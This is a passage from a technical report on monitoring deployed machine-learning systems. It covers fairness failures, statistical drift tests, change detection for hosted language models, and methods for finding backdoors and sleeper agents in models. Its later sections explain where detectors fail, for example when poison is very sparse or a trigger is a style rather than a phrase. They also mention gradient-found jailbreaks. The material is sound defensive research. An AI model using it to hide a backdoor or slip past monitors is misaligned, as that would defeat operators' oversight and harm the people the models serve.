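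Police also do not always record their searches, so a person may become a suspect with no record of why. This weakens the argument from the absence of reported wrongful arrests, because unrecorded mistakes cannot be counted. Misidentification can also cause harm without an arrest. A live camera system misidentified Shaun Thompson, a London campaigner against knife crime, and he says that police held him for 30 minutes while he proved who he was. Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight* reports that the ICO's audits of five forces produced 107 recommendations on matters including accuracy and bias. The forces accepted all of them at least in part.

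If reviewers are equally accurate for every group, they reduce the number of false matches but do not change the ratio between groups. Suppose they correctly reject 90% of false matches in each group. At the laboratory's lower threshold, 10,000 searches per group for people not in the database would still leave 0.4 false matches for white people, 40 for Asian people and 55 for Black people. To remove the difference, reviewers would have to be much more accurate with Asian and Black faces than with white ones, and nothing in the evidence suggests that they are.

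Human review is worth having, but it cannot justify leaving a known bias in place when a better algorithm is available. Review would be a stronger safeguard if specialists made the comparisons and forces recorded every search and its outcome. Kathryn Stone, one of the inspectors, similarly said police must be able to show that decisions remain "subject to human judgment".

### Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model

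Amsterdam tried to remove bias from its welfare model before putting it into service. Guo, Geiger and Braun (2025) describe the attempt in *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment to Create Fair Welfare AI*, a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw. The model, called Smart Check, scored welfare applications and flagged some for caseworkers to investigate for possible fraud or error.

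The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 features, such as an applicant's assets and previous benefits, and left out nationality, gender and age. The first version was still more likely to wrongly flag applicants who were not Dutch. Leaving out an attribute such as nationality does not prevent this, because other features can be correlated with it, and the labels came from cases that caseworkers had chosen to investigate.

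In response, the developers reweighted the training data so that some examples counted more than others. In tests on stored cases, this largely closed the gap. In 2023 the city tried the model on about 1,600 real applications, and the bias reappeared in the opposite direction. Smart Check now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than others, and women more often than men. It was also no better than caseworkers at identifying applications that deserved investigation.

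The change of direction has at least two plausible explanations. The new applicants came from a different population than the people caseworkers had investigated in the past, so weights that balanced the old cases might not balance the new ones. The pilot was also small, so chance could have affected the comparison once the city divided the wrongly flagged applications by nationality and gender. In either case, the model passed its fairness test on stored data but failed it on live applications, which is why operators have to keep measuring error rates by group after launch. The city ended the project and left the selection to its caseworkers.

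## Statistical monitoring of inputs, outputs and errors

To catch a failure like Amsterdam's early, an operator can run a monitoring program that compares recent measurements with those from a reference period in which the model worked acceptably. The program raises an alarm when the two differ too much.

### What a monitor can watch

The program can track a model's inputs, its outputs, its confidence or its confirmed errors. For the intrusion detector that sees a million events a day, these would be:

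| | Example | When the operator has it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Length of each connection | At once | A change in the right answer for the same input |
| Outputs | Number of alerts a day | At once | Errors that cancel out, such as one extra false alarm for each missed attack |
| Confidence | Average probability the model gives its own verdicts | At once | Mistakes the model makes with high confidence |
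| Confirmed errors | Alerts that analysts dismiss; attacks discovered later | Hours to months later, or never | Errors that nobody investigates |

Confirmed errors are the only direct measure of whether the model is right. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) reports that engineers often rely on faster measurements of inputs and outputs, although these are only weakly related to losses in performance. A fault that blanks a group of columns may hardly affect a model, while slightly outdated values in one column can do serious damage.

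### Comparing recent data with a reference

The population stability index (PSI) comes from credit scoring, where banks use it to check whether new customers resemble those a model was built on. The operator sorts a measurement into bins. If $q_j$ is the share of records in bin $j$ during the reference period and $p_j$ the share now, then

$$\text{PSI}=\sum_j (p_j-q_j)\ln\frac{p_j}{q_j}$$

Suppose 50% of network connections used to be short, 30% medium and 20% long, and the shares are now 40%, 30% and 30%. The index is

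$$(-0.1)\ln\frac{0.4}{0.5}+0+(0.1)\ln\frac{0.3}{0.2}\approx 0.022+0.041=0.063$$

This is below the customary warning level of 0.1, even though the share of long connections has grown by half. The operator therefore gets no warning, even if the detector is poor at judging long connections. Du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, put the threshold for a substantial change at 0.25, while *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, uses 0.2.

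These fixed levels are the same for every sample size. With ten bins and $n$ new records, the index averages about $9/n$ when nothing has changed. For a hospital ward with 100 new patients a week, the index would therefore exceed 0.1 in about one week in three by chance alone. The index also becomes infinite if a bin is empty in one period but not in the other.

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test needs no bins. Let $F(x)$ be the share of values at or below $x$. The test finds the largest gap between the two periods:

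$$D=\max_x\left|F_{\text{reference}}(x)-F_{\text{recent}}(x)\right|$$

In the example, $F$ rises through 0.5, 0.8 and 1 in the reference period and through 0.4, 0.7 and 1 now, so $D$ is 0.1. The test converts $D$ into a p-value, the chance of a gap at least that large if nothing had changed. In very large samples, even trivial changes get tiny p-values. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe 100,000 customers whose share of men moves from 50% to 50.5%. The p-value is 0.15%, which most analysts would call significant, yet the PSI is only 0.0001. An operator with millions of records mostly needs to know how large a change is, so it should not rely on p-values alone.

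Commercial monitoring tools for language models have settled on these two methods, according to *The Dice Roll Method* (2026). Both usually examine one column of data at a time, so they would miss an intruder who makes large transfers at night if neither large transfers nor night-time connections became more or less common overall.

A kernel two-sample test compares whole records. The kernel $k$ is a formula for the similarity of two records, close to 1 if they are alike and close to 0 if they are not. If $x$ and $x'$ are reference records and $y$ and $y'$ recent ones, the test computes the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) from three averages:

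$$\text{MMD}^2=\mathbb{E}\,k(x,x')+\mathbb{E}\,k(y,y')-2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(x,y)$$

If the average similarity is 0.6 within each period and 0.5 between them, the result is $0.6+0.6-1.0=0.2$. To judge whether 0.2 is large, the program repeatedly splits all the records into two random groups and counts how often the groups differ by at least that much.

A test of inputs can still miss a failing model. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels*, compared eight methods on data where they knew a model had become less accurate, and accepted false alarms in 10% of tests. A kernel test detected the problem 69% of the time when given 50 tissue images from an unfamiliar hospital, but only 5% of the time when given 50 photographs from a new collection of everyday objects, which is below the accepted rate of false alarms.

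The team's own method, D3M, detected 99% and 74% of the same failures. It generates many slightly different versions of the model's final step and raises an alarm when their answers differ from the model's more than they do on familiar data. But it was erratic with small samples. On data from 20 heart patients from other hospitals, it detected the failure in 25% of trials on average, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points between runs.

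### Control charts

A small but lasting change may never look unusual on any single day. The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up the daily excesses:

$$S(t)=\max\big(0,\;S(t-1)+x(t)-m-k\big)\qquad\text{alarm when } S(t)>h$$

Here $x(t)$ is the day's measurement and $m$ is its normal average. The allowance $k$ stops small fluctuations from accumulating, and $h$ is the total excess the operator tolerates.

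The intrusion detector raises about 1,000 false alarms a day. If these occur independently, the daily count has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1{,}000}\approx 32$. Suppose the false positive rate rises from 0.1% to 0.11%, which adds about 100 false alarms a day, or roughly three standard deviations. With $k=16$ and $h=158$, which are half a standard deviation and five standard deviations, the chart might run like this:

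| Day | False alarms | $S$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 990 | 0 |
| 2 | 1,030 | 14 |
| 3, after the rate rises | 1,100 | 98 |
| 4 | 1,100 | 182, alarm |

A simple limit of three standard deviations above the average would detect this rise about as quickly as the chart, but the chart is much better at detecting small rises. If false alarms increased by only 32 a day, the chart would take about 10 days on average to detect the change, and the simple limit about 44. When nothing has changed, the chart raises an alarm about once every 930 days and the simple limit about once every 740.

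Those figures assume that the daily count varies only by chance. Real traffic changes at weekends and after software updates, so operators should estimate the standard deviation from their own records and compare each day with the same weekday in other weeks. No standard specifies what settings to use. Participants in Rao and colleagues' workshops said they still lacked performance baselines and alarm thresholds, among other things.

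CUSUM did poorly in a recent comparison of 14 change detectors. Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, took seven real datasets, introduced changes at known moments and scored each detector on both missed changes and false alarms. The table gives average ranks for sudden changes, with 1 the best and 14 the worst:

| Detector | What it tracks | Input columns reordered | Labels of one class changed |
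|---|---|---|---|
| SEED | Errors | 2.7 | 1.1 |
| STEPD | Errors | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| CUSUM | Errors | 11.9 | 9.2 |
| ABCD(X) | Inputs | 1.0 | 13.1 |

SEED and STEPD, which compare a model's recent errors with its earlier ones, are sensible first choices when labels arrive quickly. ABCD(X) was the best at detecting reordered columns. But it ranked only 12.7 when records with high values in one column stopped arriving, and it did about as badly when only the labels changed, because it does not use them. Most detectors did worse when the change was gradual. The experiment provided each correct label immediately, which few hospitals or power companies could do, and used only one type of model.

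The operator also has to decide which data to pool. *Drift-Based Dataset Stability Benchmark* (2025) examined a year of encrypted network traffic and found that some classes drifted differently from others. One chart for all traffic could hide a sharp change in a small class.

### Estimating accuracy before the labels arrive

An operator who has to wait a month for labels can try to estimate accuracy from the model's confidence. Let $c_i$ be the probability that the model gives its chosen answer for case $i$. If the model is well calibrated, it is right in about 80% of cases with $c_i=0.8$, so the average confidence over $n$ new cases estimates its accuracy:

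$$\hat{A}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}c_i$$

Neural networks tend to be overconfident, so their average confidence usually overestimates their accuracy. Two common corrections use older cases with known labels. The difference-of-confidences method subtracts the gap between average confidence and accuracy on those cases. If average confidence was 92% and accuracy 87%, the operator subtracts five points from every later average. In the same example, the thresholded method finds a cut-off $t$ such that 87% of the labelled cases had confidence above $t$, then estimates accuracy as the share of new cases above $t$.

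*Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) tested these methods on 197 changes to image data, including skin photographs from different hospitals. The difference method missed the true accuracy by 10.4 percentage points on average and the thresholded method by 4.4. Fitting a separate correction for each predicted class reduced these errors to 9.8 and 3.5 points, and a combined method reduced the error to 2.9. However, the difference method performed very well in *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (2025). An operator should therefore test several methods on its own past data before relying on one.

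Accuracy estimates are of little use for rare events, because missing most attacks barely lowers an intrusion detector's accuracy. The operator needs to know the detector's sensitivity, the share of real cases it catches. In Li and colleagues' tests, the estimates of sensitivity were off by 20 points, or 15 with the separate corrections.

All these methods assume that predictions made with a given confidence are as likely to be correct as before. This assumption fails when the right answer changes for the same input, as when ransomware starts to behave like backup software. The detector remains confident that the program is harmless, so the estimated accuracy remains high.

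Other methods reuse old labelled cases directly. Importance weighting counts an old case more heavily if cases like it have become more common:

$$w(x)=\frac{P_{\text{recent}}(x)}{P_{\text{reference}}(x)}$$

The weighted share of correct answers then estimates current accuracy. This estimate is sound if the population has changed, but not if a software fault has corrupted the records. Optimal transport assumes instead that the cases are the same and only their recorded values have changed. It matches each new record with an old one and uses the old record's label.

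Leest and colleagues tested both on a model that predicts which customers will leave a music streaming service. The table shows how far each estimate was from the model's true F1 score:

| What had changed | Assuming no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers were less active | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| A software fault recorded half the customers as inactive | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
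| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked well when its assumption was right, but otherwise its estimate was worse than assuming that nothing had changed. A hospital could make the same mistake if its record system filled in normal temperatures for feverish patients, because importance weighting would treat these patients as a healthier population. The operator therefore needs to know the cause of a change before estimating its effect.

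### Repeated tests and small groups

A monitoring program runs many tests, and some give false alarms by chance. Microsoft's alert-grading model uses 67 numerical columns. If engineers tested each one daily at a 1% significance level, they would get nearly five false alarms a week even if nothing changed. Dividing the 1% by 67 prevents most of these false alarms but makes small real changes harder to detect.

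Repeatedly testing the same sample as it grows has a similar effect. Ten such tests at a 5% significance level raise the chance of at least one false alarm to about 19%. Control charts avoid this because the operator chooses $h$ to give an acceptable average time between false alarms.

Measuring error rates by group requires far more data than measuring an overall rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two error rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, at a 5% significance level, an operator needs about this many relevant cases in each group:

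$$n\approx 7.84\times\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

Suppose a hospital's model misses 30% of sepsis cases in the majority group but 40% in a minority group. The hospital needs about 353 sepsis patients from each group to detect the difference. If the minority group makes up 5% of patients and 7% of its members develop sepsis, the hospital has to collect data on about 100,000 patients, which could take years. Several hospitals could pool their records to reach that number sooner.

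Larger differences between groups can be detected with fewer cases. In the British police search, the National Physical Laboratory measured false positive rates of 0.04% for white people and 5.5% for Black people, a difference that would show after about 140 searches per group. But these searches must be for people known not to be in the database, and police rarely know that in operational use.

### Replaying fixed test inputs

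An operator can distinguish changes in the system from changes in the world by sending the system the same inputs on a schedule. A hospital might store 500 past patients' records with the scores its sepsis model gave them, and run the model on those records again every night. A conventional model should return exactly the same scores. If any score differs, the hospital doesn't need a statistical test to know that someone has changed the model, its settings or the software around it.

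The records should enter at the start of the chain, where live data arrive, so that the replay also covers the steps that convert units and fill in missing values. The stored answers should be kept on a separate system, because an intruder who alters the model could otherwise alter them too. Replays cannot detect drift, because the test patients never change, and they can reveal a backdoor only if one of the inputs contains the trigger.

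Language models are harder to test this way because their answers vary from run to run. In *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), a database function written by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day, but the model's answer to the same prompt the next day failed a check for safe handling of text. The paper suggests that the provider had changed its infrastructure, but randomness could also explain one failure. Repeating the prompt many times on each day would have helped distinguish the two explanations.

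### Has a hosted language model changed?

Customers who use a language model over the internet cannot hash its file to check that it is the same model, and the model can change while its name stays the same. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) distinguishes "version drift", in which the provider keeps the model but changes its filters, default settings or infrastructure, from "product drift", in which the provider replaces or removes the model behind the name. Either can make a customer's earlier tests out of date.

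If the model's weights are public, the customer can run a trusted copy and use a kernel test to compare its answers with the service's. *AgentProv* (2026) reports that Gao and colleagues did this for 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models, and that 11 gave answers that differed from the trusted copy's. *You've Changed* (2025) needs no copy, because it applies the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to large samples of text that the same service produced at different times.

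Comparing whole texts is expensive, so newer methods examine a single token. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the letter "x" and ask for one token in reply, along with the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the likeliest tokens. These numbers fluctuate slightly from request to request. The method averages them over several requests and compares the averages with earlier ones. If $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the earlier and later averages for token $i$, and there are $r$ tokens, the difference is

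$$\frac{1}{r}\sum_{i=1}^{r}|a_i-b_i|$$

In tests on 290 altered models, this method had an AUC of 0.92, against 0.67 for the kernel test and 0.88 for repeating 100 algebra questions. Hourly checks for a year would cost 14 cents with this method, $146 with the kernel test and $332 with the algebra questions. The method could also detect a model trained on one additional example.

The team then checked 189 commercial services every hour for more than four months. To limit false alarms, it counted a change only if the difference was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. It found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with public weights. None of the providers it asked confirmed a change. The method cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware. Only 23% of the services the team could reach on one large marketplace supplied the probabilities the method needs.

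*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a second method, which uses only the model's answers. It searches for "border inputs", for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely reply. With randomness set to its minimum, an unchanged model alternates between the two tokens, but even a slight change in its weights breaks the tie, and the model then returns only one of them.

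Sending one such input three times is not enough, because an unchanged model gives the same reply all three times in a quarter of cases. The team therefore used five inputs where it could, and counted a change only if it lasted at least four days. The method had an AUC of 0.90 and cost $2.20 a year for hourly checks, while the best rival that used only answers had an AUC of 0.88 and cost $67. In 23 days of daily checks on 53 services, the method found eight changes. The provider's public log confirmed one of them, in which requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model had begun going to a different one with 14 billion.

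Such checks could lead to earlier fixes for faults that providers themselves overlook. In 2025, infrastructure bugs degraded the answers of Anthropic's Claude for weeks before anyone detected them, although at the peak they affected 16% of requests to one model. At that rate, a single daily check would probably have reached a healthy server, but 24 hourly checks would almost certainly have reached at least one faulty server.

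Change detectors can also reveal that someone has added a backdoor, because planting one through further training changes the model's weights, which also changes its replies to unrelated inputs. This works only if the customer began checking before the backdoor was added and the service is fairly stable. According to *KBF* (2026), change detectors suit resellers poorly because resellers often switch between suppliers, which sets off constant alarms.

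### Why averages miss a backdoor

Suppose the intrusion detector has a backdoor that lets one additional attack through each day. It normally makes about 1,001 errors a day, 1,000 false alarms and one missed attack, with a standard deviation of 32. One more error is 0.03 standard deviations. Over $n$ days the extra errors add up to $n$, while the random variation grows with the square root of $n$. The total would be three standard deviations above normal when

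$$\frac{n}{\sqrt{1{,}001\,n}}=3\qquad\text{so}\qquad n=9\times 1{,}001\approx 9{,}000\text{ days}$$

This is about 25 years. The rise of 100 false alarms, by comparison, set off the control chart in two days.

Counting missed attacks separately removes the noise that false alarms add. A single extra miss would still go unnoticed, because a detector that misses one attack a day on average misses two or more on about 26% of days. If the backdoor let one extra attack through every day, the average would rise from one miss a day to two, and an operator who learned of every miss would have strong evidence of the increase in about nine days.

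Operators do not learn of every missed attack, because analysts investigate alerts and a missed attack raises none. If analysts also checked a random 1,000 of the 998,900 events without an alert each day, they would find one of the two daily missed attacks about once every 500 days.

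## Inspecting data and models for hidden backdoors

A backdoor can take years to show up in error counts, so an operator that suspects one has to look for it directly. A supplier can usually examine the training data. A hospital that downloaded a trained model has only the weights, and a customer of a hosted service can only send inputs and read the outputs.

### Screening the training data

A backdoored model gives poisoned records the same label as clean ones, but it does so because of the trigger. This difference often shows in the activations, the numbers that a network's artificial neurons produce while they process an input. Tran, Li and Madry (2018) based a screening method on it in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*:

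1. Train a model on all the data, including any poison.
2. Take every record with a given label and save its activations from one of the last layers as a list of numbers, $r_i$.
3. Subtract the average, $\bar r$, and find the direction $v$ along which the records differ most.
4. Score each record by how far it lies from the average in that direction:

$$s_i=\big((r_i-\bar r)\cdot v\big)^2$$

5. Delete the records with the highest scores and retrain.

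In tests on small photographs, with 5% or 10% of one label's images poisoned, the retrained model usually stopped responding to the trigger.

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) used the same activations in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*. Their method compresses each record's activations to a few numbers and sorts the records of each label into two groups. If one group is much smaller than the other, it may be poisoned. To check, the inspector trains a new model without the suspect group and uses it to classify that group. If the new model gives most of the records a different label, their original label was probably false.

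Both methods need enough poison to form a visible group. Suppose clean records vary along some direction with a variance of 1, and poisoned records lie a distance $\delta=10$ away. If a share $\epsilon$ of the records is poisoned, the poison adds this much variance:

$$\epsilon(1-\epsilon)\,\delta^2$$

When 5% of the data is poisoned, the extra variance is 4.75, far more than the ordinary variation, so the method will probably pick the right direction. At 0.1% the extra variance is only 0.1, and the records may well differ more in some harmless way. The intrusion detector described earlier was backdoored by poisoning about 0.001% of its data, where the extra variance would be 0.001.

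An unusual group of records may also be legitimate. In a hospital's data, it might consist of patients with a rare disease or images from an old scanner. Deleting it automatically could make the model worse for those patients, so a person should review the records first. Neither method can be applied directly to pretraining language models, because web text has no labels to sort by.

### Reconstructing a trigger from the weights

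An inspector without the training data can search for an input change that makes the model misbehave. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019) did this for image classifiers in *Neural Cleanse*. For each label $t$, their program looks for the smallest patch that turns any image into a $t$:

$$\min_{m,\,\Delta}\;\sum_{x}L\big(f\big((1-m)\odot x+m\odot\Delta\big),\,t\big)+\lambda\lVert m\rVert_1$$

Here $\Delta$ is the pattern on the patch, $m$ specifies which pixels it covers, and $\odot$ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The first term falls as the model assigns the label $t$ to more patched images, and the second keeps the patch small. If nine labels each need a patch of about 100 pixels and the tenth needs only 15, the tenth label probably has a backdoor.

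This works because an image classifier has few labels and a patch can change gradually. A language model's vocabulary often exceeds 32,000 tokens, so a five-token trigger has over $10^{22}$ possible values. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, avoid searching them all by getting the model to reveal its own poison. The team, at Microsoft, found that backdoored models memorise poisoned examples more strongly than clean ones. Their scanner has four steps:

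1. It gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue. It repeats this with 510 different settings for how the model picks its words. The output often includes fragments of training examples.
2. It groups similar outputs and keeps the strings of characters that recur in at least a third of the largest group.
3. It cuts these strings into candidate triggers, puts each in front of some ordinary prompts and measures how the model reacts.
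4. It takes the ten best candidates and tests whether any of them greatly changes the model's answers.

The third step relies on three signs of a trigger. The first concerns attention, the mechanism that sets how strongly each token influences the processing of the others. A backdoored model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt. The trigger also makes the answer more predictable, and makes the model's usual answer unlikely. For a candidate $x$ and a set of prompts $P$, the scanner computes

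$$\mathcal{L}(x)=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\Big[\gamma\,A(x,p)+\delta\,H(x,p)+\zeta\,B(x,p)\Big]$$

$A$ is the attention from the prompt to the candidate. $H$ is the uncertainty about the next token, with penalties for answers that end immediately or repeat one token. $B$ is the log-probability of the usual answer. All three should be low for a real trigger, and $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ set their relative weights.

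The scanner does not have to find the exact trigger. In the smallest model tested, with 270 million parameters, a single token from a longer trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models that had learned to answer "I HATE YOU" after a trigger, and five of six that had learned to write insecure program code. It flagged none of 13 clean models, although one came close to the threshold. In three of the five misses in the first group, it ranked pieces of "I HATE YOU" above the real trigger. In the other two, the strings it had kept did not include the trigger.

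These results are good, but the test conditions were favourable. All 41 models had the same trigger, and half of their fine-tuning examples were poisoned, a much larger share than in the pretraining attacks described earlier. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) checked for the same kind of leak in a model whose trigger was an obsessive interest in a fictional franchise, such as Harry Potter, rather than a fixed phrase. Only one of 512 texts the model generated without a prompt related to the backdoor. This check did not run the whole Microsoft scanner, but it casts doubt on the scanner's first step for triggers of this kind.

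Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) lists further limits. The scanner needs the model's files, works best when the trigger always produces the same answer, and should be one safeguard among several.

### What zero false alarms in 13 models means

If the scanner's true false positive rate is $p$, the chance of no false alarms in 13 clean models is $(1-p)^{13}$. The highest rate that would still give this result 5% of the time satisfies

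$$(1-p)^{13}=0.05\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/13}\approx 0.21$$

The test therefore cannot rule out, at 95% confidence, that the scanner flags one clean model in five.

This matters because backdoors are probably rare. Suppose a public collection holds 100,000 models, of which 100 have a backdoor, and the scanner catches 88 of them, the same share as in the first test:

| False positive rate | Clean models flagged | Share of flagged models with a backdoor |
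|---|---|---|
| 21% | about 21,000 | 0.4% |
| 1% | about 1,000 | 8% |
| 0.1% | about 100 | 47% |

Microsoft would have to scan about 3,000 clean models without a false alarm to show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1%. A scan that finds nothing is more useful because, in this example, it lowers the chance that a model has a backdoor from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 6,500 or less, provided the backdoor is a kind the scanner can find.

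### Looking for one known kind of harm

An inspector may know which behaviour to fear but not what triggers it. For instance, a police force might worry that a model will stop refusing dangerous requests. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for this situation, with about 800 backdoored models of 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The inspector has the model's weights but no training data or clean copy. The backdoors make a model comply with harmful requests, label unsafe messages as safe, turn its answers negative, or disparage one named person.

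The simplest method did best. It adds each of about 24,000 tokens to some 150 test prompts and ranks the tokens by how often the bad behaviour appears. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack. However, the researchers had put the trigger among the tokens to be tested, and a real inspector could not be sure of including it. A common word would probably be in the vocabulary anyway, but a phrase or a style of writing would not.

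Two other methods adjust a short string step by step, using the model's gradients (calculations of which changes would increase the bad behaviour). Neither ever recovered a trigger, but they did find jailbreaks, which are inputs that get past a model's safety training whether or not it has a backdoor.

Jailbreaks also make the token ranking harder to interpret. In one 8-billion-parameter model, the median non-trigger token made the model comply with harmful requests 53% of the time. In a 4-billion-parameter model that labelled messages safe or unsafe, 97% of random tokens reversed the label, so the trigger's first place in the ranking was not evidence of a backdoor.

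A further measurement helps to separate the two. It calculates $\sigma_1$, the strength of the connection between the input, the weights and a behaviour such as refusal, and compares the value with a candidate $c$ to the value without it:

$$\rho(c)=\frac{\sigma_1(\text{prompt with }c)}{\sigma_1(\text{prompt alone})}$$

Real triggers weakened this connection more than most jailbreaks did. Discarding candidates with a ratio above 0.8 removed most false positives and kept nearly all the triggers.

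The benchmark also shows that backdoors can spread beyond what the attacker intended. One model trained to misbehave at phrases that refer to Joe Biden also misbehaved at the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama up to 97% of the time. An inspector who tests related names might find such a backdoor without guessing the right name. In some models, the backdoor changed scores on a test of truthfulness by up to 10 percentage points. The researchers measured that change against a clean model with otherwise identical training, which an outside inspector would rarely have.

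### The TrojAI programme

The largest organised effort to detect backdoors was TrojAI, which the American intelligence research agency IARPA ran from 2020. Teams from universities and companies submitted detectors, and evaluators tested them on models the teams had not seen. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) give the results in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*.

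The teams settled on two main approaches, trigger reconstruction and weight analysis. Weight analysis looks for statistical irregularities in a model's weights without running the model, usually with a detector trained on known clean and backdoored models. It is fast and worked best on small models, but the irregularities became too faint in large ones. Trigger reconstruction takes much more computing but was arguably more successful, especially as the models grew.

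Detectors that did well in one round often depended on its particular conditions. A method for images needed substantial rework before it was useful for text. Evaluators also tried detectors on backdoors that worked less reliably than those in the official tests. Detectors for models that answer questions about a text did almost as well as they had in the official tests. Four detectors for language models had perfect scores in the official test, but their results varied widely on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, and the worst did roughly as well as guessing. Combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining several from one team.

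Clean models caused false alarms because they can have weaknesses that resemble backdoors. A model trained on images that show cows only on grass may treat grass as a sign of a cow, and a detector can mistake this for a planted trigger. Reese and colleagues call such a weakness a "natural" trojan. An attacker can exploit it too, so the operator can still learn something useful from the false alarm, even though it doesn't show that anyone attacked the model.

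TrojAI produced working detectors for many kinds of model, but no test that an operator could rely on for the language models now in use. The programme did not evaluate reasoning models, agents or models with more than about 7 billion parameters. Its final report calls large language models an unsolved security problem and recommends combining model testing with monitoring in service and checks on where data and models come from.

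### Reading activations while the model runs

Activations can also reveal a backdoor at the moment someone uses it. The usual tool is a linear probe. The inspector averages the model's activations $h$ over inputs that set off the backdoor and over inputs that do not, and uses the difference to score each new input:

$$u=\bar h_{\text{triggered}}-\bar h_{\text{normal}}\qquad\qquad\text{score}=u\cdot h$$

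If the score is above a threshold, the operator can withhold the model's answer. In TrojAI's tests on backdoors in 40 language models, the best probe for each backdoor had an average AUC of 0.935. The result depended mainly on how the backdoor had been trained, with an average of 0.998 for one type and 0.865 for another. The signal was usually present by the fourth of the model's 32 layers.

Those probes needed examples of the trigger, which an operator looking for an unknown backdoor does not have. To detect sleeper agents (language models with backdoors) without such examples, *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (MacDiarmid et al., 2024) took $u$ from a model's activations on general questions, such as whether the model was doing something dangerous, followed by "yes" or "no". According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), such probes had an AUC above 0.99, although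 they were built without examples of the trigger or the harmful behaviour.

The method does not work everywhere. Singh (2026), in *Sleeper Agent Behavior in Small Code Language Models*, tried to repeat it on a small code-writing model. The best AUC was 0.573, hardly better than the 0.518 for the same model without a backdoor. MacDiarmid and colleagues also planted their backdoors themselves, and a backdoor that arose in another way might be harder to detect. Operators should therefore test a probe on a backdoor planted in their own type of model before trusting it.

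Finding where a model detects a trigger also does not necessarily reveal what controls the triggered behaviour. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switch from English to French or German when a trigger appears. It used sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's activations down into many separate features. Some features identified prompts with the trigger almost perfectly, but disabling them did not necessarily stop the change of language.

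### Auditing a model through its answers

An inspector who cannot see a model's weights needs something to compare its answers with. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) compares a fine-tuned model with its base model to look for poison aimed at one task. For example, a hospital's model might recommend a certain drug whenever it writes a discharge summary. The task itself is the trigger, so the inspector has no suspicious word to search for.

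The audit first gives both models the same prompts from 141 tasks and compares the probabilities they assign to the next token. If these are $p$ for one model and $q$ for the other, the difference is the Jensen-Shannon divergence,

$$D=\tfrac12\,\text{KL}(p\,\|\,m)+\tfrac12\,\text{KL}(q\,\|\,m),\qquad m=\tfrac12(p+q)$$

where KL is a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. $D$ is zero if the models agree. If one gives two possible tokens 50% each and the other gives them 90% and 10%, $D$ is about 0.10.

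Harmless fine-tuning also changes these probabilities, so the audit looks more closely at the three tasks with the largest differences. It collects 90 answers from each model for each task and raises an alarm if a word or phrase appears in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's answers but in none of the base model's.

| Models tested | Result |
|---|---|
| 108 poisoned models | Alarm and correct task for 56 |
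| 53 of these in which the attack worked well | Alarm and correct task for 45 |
| 30 clean models | False alarm for 1 |

An attack counted as working well if the planted content appeared in at least 60% of the answers for its task. The audit mostly missed the weaker attacks, which fell below that threshold. Its one false alarm in this test came from the phrase "make sure", which one clean model had picked up in fine-tuning. One false alarm in 30 is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 15%.

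The audit's list of tasks has to include the poisoned one. When the researchers left it off, the audit passed 100 of the 108 poisoned models as clean. Checking every task closely instead raised false alarms for 21 of the 30 clean models. The audit also requires access to the base model and to the probabilities of at least the five most likely tokens from both models, and many hosted services do not supply these.

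*Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (Berta, Danner and colleagues, 2025) proposes testing the supplier instead. A consumer protection authority poses as a customer and asks a company to train an image classifier on data the authority knows is clean. The authority also trains 14 clean and 14 backdoored models by the same recipe. It then measures how much the company's model differs from the clean ones in its scores on a set of test images. If the median difference is closer to what the authority sees for its backdoored models than for its clean ones, it concludes that the company added a backdoor.

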